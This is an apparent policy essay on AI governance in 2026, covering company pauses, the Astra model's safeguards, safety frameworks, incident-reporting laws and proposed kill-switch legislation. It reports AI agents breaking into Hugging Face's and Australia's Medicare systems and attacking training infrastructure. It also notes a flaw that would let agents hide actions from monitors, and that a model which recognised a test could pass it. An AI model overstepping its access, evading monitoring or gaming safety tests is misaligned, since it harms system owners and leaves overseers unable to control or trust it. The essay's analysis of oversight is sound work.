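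Anthropic has also changed its position on pausing. In mid-August it argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September it too had paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Six months earlier it had removed the commitment to pause from its policy, though it later clarified that it could still choose to pause.

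### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of the test prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Filters outside the model should block some of the attempts that get past it, and repeated attempts may attract attention.

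OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test would have done equally well. OpenAI added monitoring that could stop Astra in the middle of a task, and gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt customers' harmless work.

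OpenAI had set the threshold, run these tests and judged the results good enough. It also decided for itself when to end the second pause, after AI agents had attacked its training systems and it had repaired the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, disclosed that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

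### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest scorer could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks.

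Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or said which capabilities would lead them to pause development. They also generally lacked a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had listed. This last gap has looked more serious since the summer of 2026, when the behaviour that led OpenAI to pause surprised most of the company.

The grades measure what companies promise, not whether they will keep those promises. A company could raise its score by promising a pause it never intends to make. Anthropic might lose marks for having withdrawn a promise it did not expect to keep.

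### Boards and trusts

A board can make a limit harder for executives to drop, but it needs support from staff and investors. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. After it did, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board had used its most drastic power and explained its decision poorly. Blocking a single release would be a much smaller step, and staff and investors would probably find it easier to accept.

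OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay releases since September 2024. thevergetoday's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on some of Meta's content decisions. OpenAI formed its committee from its own directors, while the Oversight Board's members do not sit on Meta's board of directors. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. OpenAI would now have to answer to two states if it abolished the committee, which makes this limit more like a law than an ordinary board decision. But OpenAI's main posts about Astra do not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee influenced the delay.

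Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to eventually choose a majority of the board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Trust. The strictest check applies to the justification that is easiest to abuse. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

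The policy itself is easier to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, which has no veto under this rule. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, though one revision strengthened the Trust by letting it demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

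Employees may be a stronger check than either body. Anthropic has promised to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and not to use contracts to stop staff raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Staff could use the same threat to defend a limit, if enough of them cared more about the limit than about the value of their shares.

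### Limits that competitors share

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause would disappear if its competitors were bound by the same limit. Suppose two companies will each lose $5 billion, mostly from accidents, if both race, but only $2 billion if both pause. If one pauses alone, it loses $6 billion, because it loses customers and the other's accidents still harm it, while the other loses only $1 billion. Each company is $1 billion better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and lose $5 billion each. If both agreed to a binding penalty of more than $1 billion for breaking a joint pause, each would be better off pausing.

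Karnofsky doubts that the industry is in this position. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as a chance to overtake them. Such a company would not want a joint pause, so the leaders could not bind it by agreement alone.

Both leading developers have nevertheless moved towards joint limits. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, but said that the leading companies would have to take part and prove that they had stopped. By November, its chief executive, Amodei, was calling for a legal limit on the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.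 Anthropic had already begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', without waiting for other companies to do the same.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the measure. In September he had argued that the need for defences against other AI was the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but that it must not "become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

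Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It equals one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model, without needing a separate test for each danger.

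Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected companies to respond to the limit by using more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in the summer. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

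Companies usually want their models to score well on a test, but under this limit they would want a poor score. A model can get worse at predicting ordinary text while remaining just as good at writing code, so a company could stay within the limit without making its model much less useful. Developers would at least have to agree on which version of a model to test and which text to use, and they would probably need an outsider to run the test.

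## What does the law require after release?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on what developers must do when advanced AI goes wrong. Only a legislature can change these laws, whereas an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework. Most of the legal duties concern notifying an authority, and far fewer concern stopping the system.

### Deadlines for reporting

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that supplies one must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after its sale or release. If the company finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must also report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that this term covers only harm that has happened, not near misses.

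None of these duties has yet taken effect for high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as toys.

If a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, its developer must already report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies that have signed a code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have committed to fixed deadlines for these reports. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

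California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Deadline once the company knows | Who is told | Largest fine |
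|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | National market regulator | Each country sets its own for a missed report |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Yes, for signatories | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the Act) |
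| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority that can respond | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's largest fine would be €600 million. California's largest fine would equal about half an hour of the company's turnover.

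A large developer can also incur a fine under SB 53 for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives self-imposed limits some legal force. But the developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which a developer might have to report before any harm occurs, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

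### The Australian breach as a test

An OpenAI model gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. The first two dates are in US time and fell a day later in Australia. The deadlines in the table run from 11 August.

| Last day to report | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | California and New York, 24 hours | No. There was no sign that anyone was about to die or be seriously hurt |
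| 13 August | EU Act and code, 2 days | No. There was no known serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 14 August | New York, 72 hours | No. The law was not in force, and the breach does not seem to fit its definition |
| 16 August | EU code, 5 days | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 21 August | EU Act and code, 10 days | No. There was no known death |
| 26 August | California, 15 days | Probably not |
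| 26 August | EU Act and code, 15 days | No under the Act, whose high-risk duties had not begun. Unlikely under the code, without proof of serious harm |

The EU code fits this case most closely. Signatories promise to report incidents throughout a model's life, so it may not matter that OpenAI had not released this model. It is less clear whether European rules apply to a model that was not on the European market when it broke into a computer in Australia.

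California's definition covers the breach only if the model deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, which the known facts do not suggest. A developer therefore does not always have to tell California when its AI model breaks into a government system.

Even if all these deadlines had applied, Services Australia might not have been told. The reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and none of these rules requires a developer whose model has entered someone else's system to warn the owner. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to warn people about some breaches of their data, but that duty falls on whoever controls the data, and the portal's owner did not know about the breach.

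The deadlines also start only when the developer finds out, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Under rules like these, a company that never searches its old records never faces a deadline, unless it also has a duty to monitor.

### Evidence from 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tested whether real incidents triggered duties of this kind. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480.

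The researchers compared these incidents with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. They used software to search the reports and database entries for evidence. For example, words about a recall, suspension or shutdown counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

In 77.1% of the incidents, the software found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU Act requires. It also found no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents that seemed serious enough to need one. Recalls, suspensions or removals were more common. They followed 57.5% of the incidents, usually after the harm had happened and outsiders had complained.

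These figures do not show how often companies broke the law. The EU's monitoring duty was not in force when any of the incidents happened, and many took place outside Europe. Companies may also have monitored their systems carefully without journalists reporting it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured public evidence, and they have not yet checked the software's coding against legal experts' judgement.

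Companies detected 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, and 87.5% of these at least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the comparison is partly circular. The software treated how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves would tend to score higher.

The study is more useful as a description of how the public learns about AI failures. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found 95% of the incidents in the sample. Their true share is probably lower, because companies find and fix some faults quietly. Even so, public accountability evidently depends heavily on outsiders.

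### Systems used only inside a company

Outsiders can rarely do this for a system a company uses only internally. Neither the Medicare breach nor the one at Hugging Face involved a released model.

The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Its coverage of general-purpose models is less certain, because the relevant article mentions only placing them on the market. But the Act's introductory text treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps* argues that this would cover most models that companies use for real work. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a model that speeds up the development of commercial products should not qualify.

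Even where the Act applies, regulators learn less about internal models than about released ones. Under the code, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it puts the model on the market. If the developer uses a model only internally, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, and a report if something goes badly wrong.

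The California and New York laws deal with internal use more directly. Large developers must send regulators a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The summaries contain the developer's conclusions but not the underlying test results, and neither law sets up a way to check those conclusions.

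New York will also make large developers register every two years. Officials will then know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are running. California instead protects some employees who report dangers, a protection that *Internal Deployment Gaps* did not find in New York's law. An employee who can safely speak up may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a summary is misleading.

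Frequent small changes can also escape disclosure, because a company has to decide for itself which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose it improves an internal model by 1% every working day and treats any change below 5% as minor. After 60 working days the model is about 82% better, and no change has required a disclosure. Regulators could prevent this by making the company compare each version with a fixed baseline, as the FDA does for medical software.

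### Who can order a stop

The European Commission has the broadest dedicated power. When the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. National regulators have similar powers over high-risk systems and can act against a dangerous system even if it complies with the rules, which would be useful in a case like the Boeing 737 MAX.

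SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on reports and fines and do not create a special power to halt a model. States can still go to court under their general laws. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The federal government has no law designed for stopping AI models after release, but it has already stopped two by other means. Its use of export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to both from 12 June until 1 July 2026, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported. Two proposals would create a specific power to do this, with very different standards of proof.

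| | European Commission | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Anthropic's draft (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What is needed | A finding that the step is necessary and appropriate | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | Proof of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
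| Does harm have to come first? | No | Not always | No |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down its system after unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Secretary could also do so if a model hid its actions from monitoring or interfered with an order to shut it down, even if it had harmed nobody.

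The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also go to court, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill became public two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but its text is dated 13 July. It might not have covered that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models reached another company's computers. The bill also applies only to technology that a company makes available to others, so it may not cover a model used only internally.

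### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and the company confirmed the draft was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation.

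Most of the criticism was about how hard it would be to stop a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

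Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and that each order would expire after 45 days. He was also unsure whether a credible 10% chance of disaster in the next year would count as imminent. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion, but a judge might still find the danger too uncertain or distant to justify an order.

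The draft would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One clause seemed intended to stop states from halting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but because of a drafting error it would not have done so.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. It had quarrelled with the Trump administration all year, and an official who can stop any model overnight can use the threat to extract favours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than a rival House bill, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and said that limiting these powers might make sense for someone who distrusted the executive branch.

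Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard should not be impossible to meet. He promised to revise the clauses on state law. He also pointed out two improvements on earlier proposals. A court could halt a model's use inside a company as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. That reporting duty would have suited the Medicare breach better than any deadline now in force.

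Mowshowitz thought a judge should hear the arguments only after the model had been switched off, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. This seems a better compromise than Anthropic's, since a company could still challenge an abusive order. Also, a mistaken pause of a few days would usually do much less harm than a catastrophe. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general apply to the court too, so that public safety would not depend on one federal official being willing to act.

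On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stronger law, which would let the government block a model that failed safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and companies that followed them would still be liable for harm they caused. This answers several of the critics, but the standard of proof will depend on wording that nobody has written yet.

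### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Whoever can stop a model needs reliable information about it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for testing advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea by September.

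FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, whose fees fund it. A similar organisation for AI could pay specialists more than a government department can and update its tests without waiting for Congress.

The companies under inspection would be paying the inspectors, so they might press for tests they already knew they could pass, or for rules that large companies could afford to follow more easily than new competitors. FINRA has the same conflict of interest, but the SEC supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI company, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the verdict.

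Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to set standards for the measurements, pass on the results of failed tests and make the company fix the faults.

Letting developers choose among private evaluators creates a similar conflict. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from developers, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

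Suppose five evaluators each have a 70% chance of rejecting a particular dangerous model. If they judge independently, a developer that can try all five has about an 83% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7^5). A regulator could prevent this by licensing the evaluators, assigning one to each developer and requiring every result to reach the government. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop developers shopping for evaluators.

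### Review dates and expiry clauses

The Collingridge dilemma also applies to laws. Legislators have to define a dangerous model before they know which models will be dangerous, and if the law is hard to undo, any mistakes in it are hard to correct.

A review date makes officials reconsider a rule regularly. The EU Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether its list of high-risk uses needs changing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature does not have to adopt them. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year. That would be faster, but a Secretary hostile to the law could use the power to narrow it. Anthropic's draft would have given the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards,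 so only Congress could have tightened those standards.

An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, included a three-year block on new state rules in some areas. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, on 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, had proposed letting stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

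Critics of these devices argue that each date gives companies another chance to lobby and a reason to delay spending on a rule that may soon disappear. Deadlines can also move without an expiry clause. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for systems such as hiring software by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Companies that had waited saved money compared with those that had paid to prepare on time, and they may well wait again as the new deadline of December 2027 approaches.

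Expiry clauses also mean that a rule lapses if lawmakers do nothing. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would each renew a safety rule 70% of the time. If their decisions were independent, the rule would survive about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice their decisions are related, so the true figure would be higher, but opponents could still end the rule by blocking renewal at any one of the three.

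Expiry dates therefore make more sense for exemptions and for federal blocks on state law than for safety duties. The companies that benefit from an exemption would then have to persuade legislators to renew it. Safety duties could instead have regular reviews and stay in force during them. The same reasoning applies to orders against a particular model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove its whole case again every 45 days. If the order instead lasted until the developer showed that it had fixed the fault, the burden of proof would fall on the people who know the model best.
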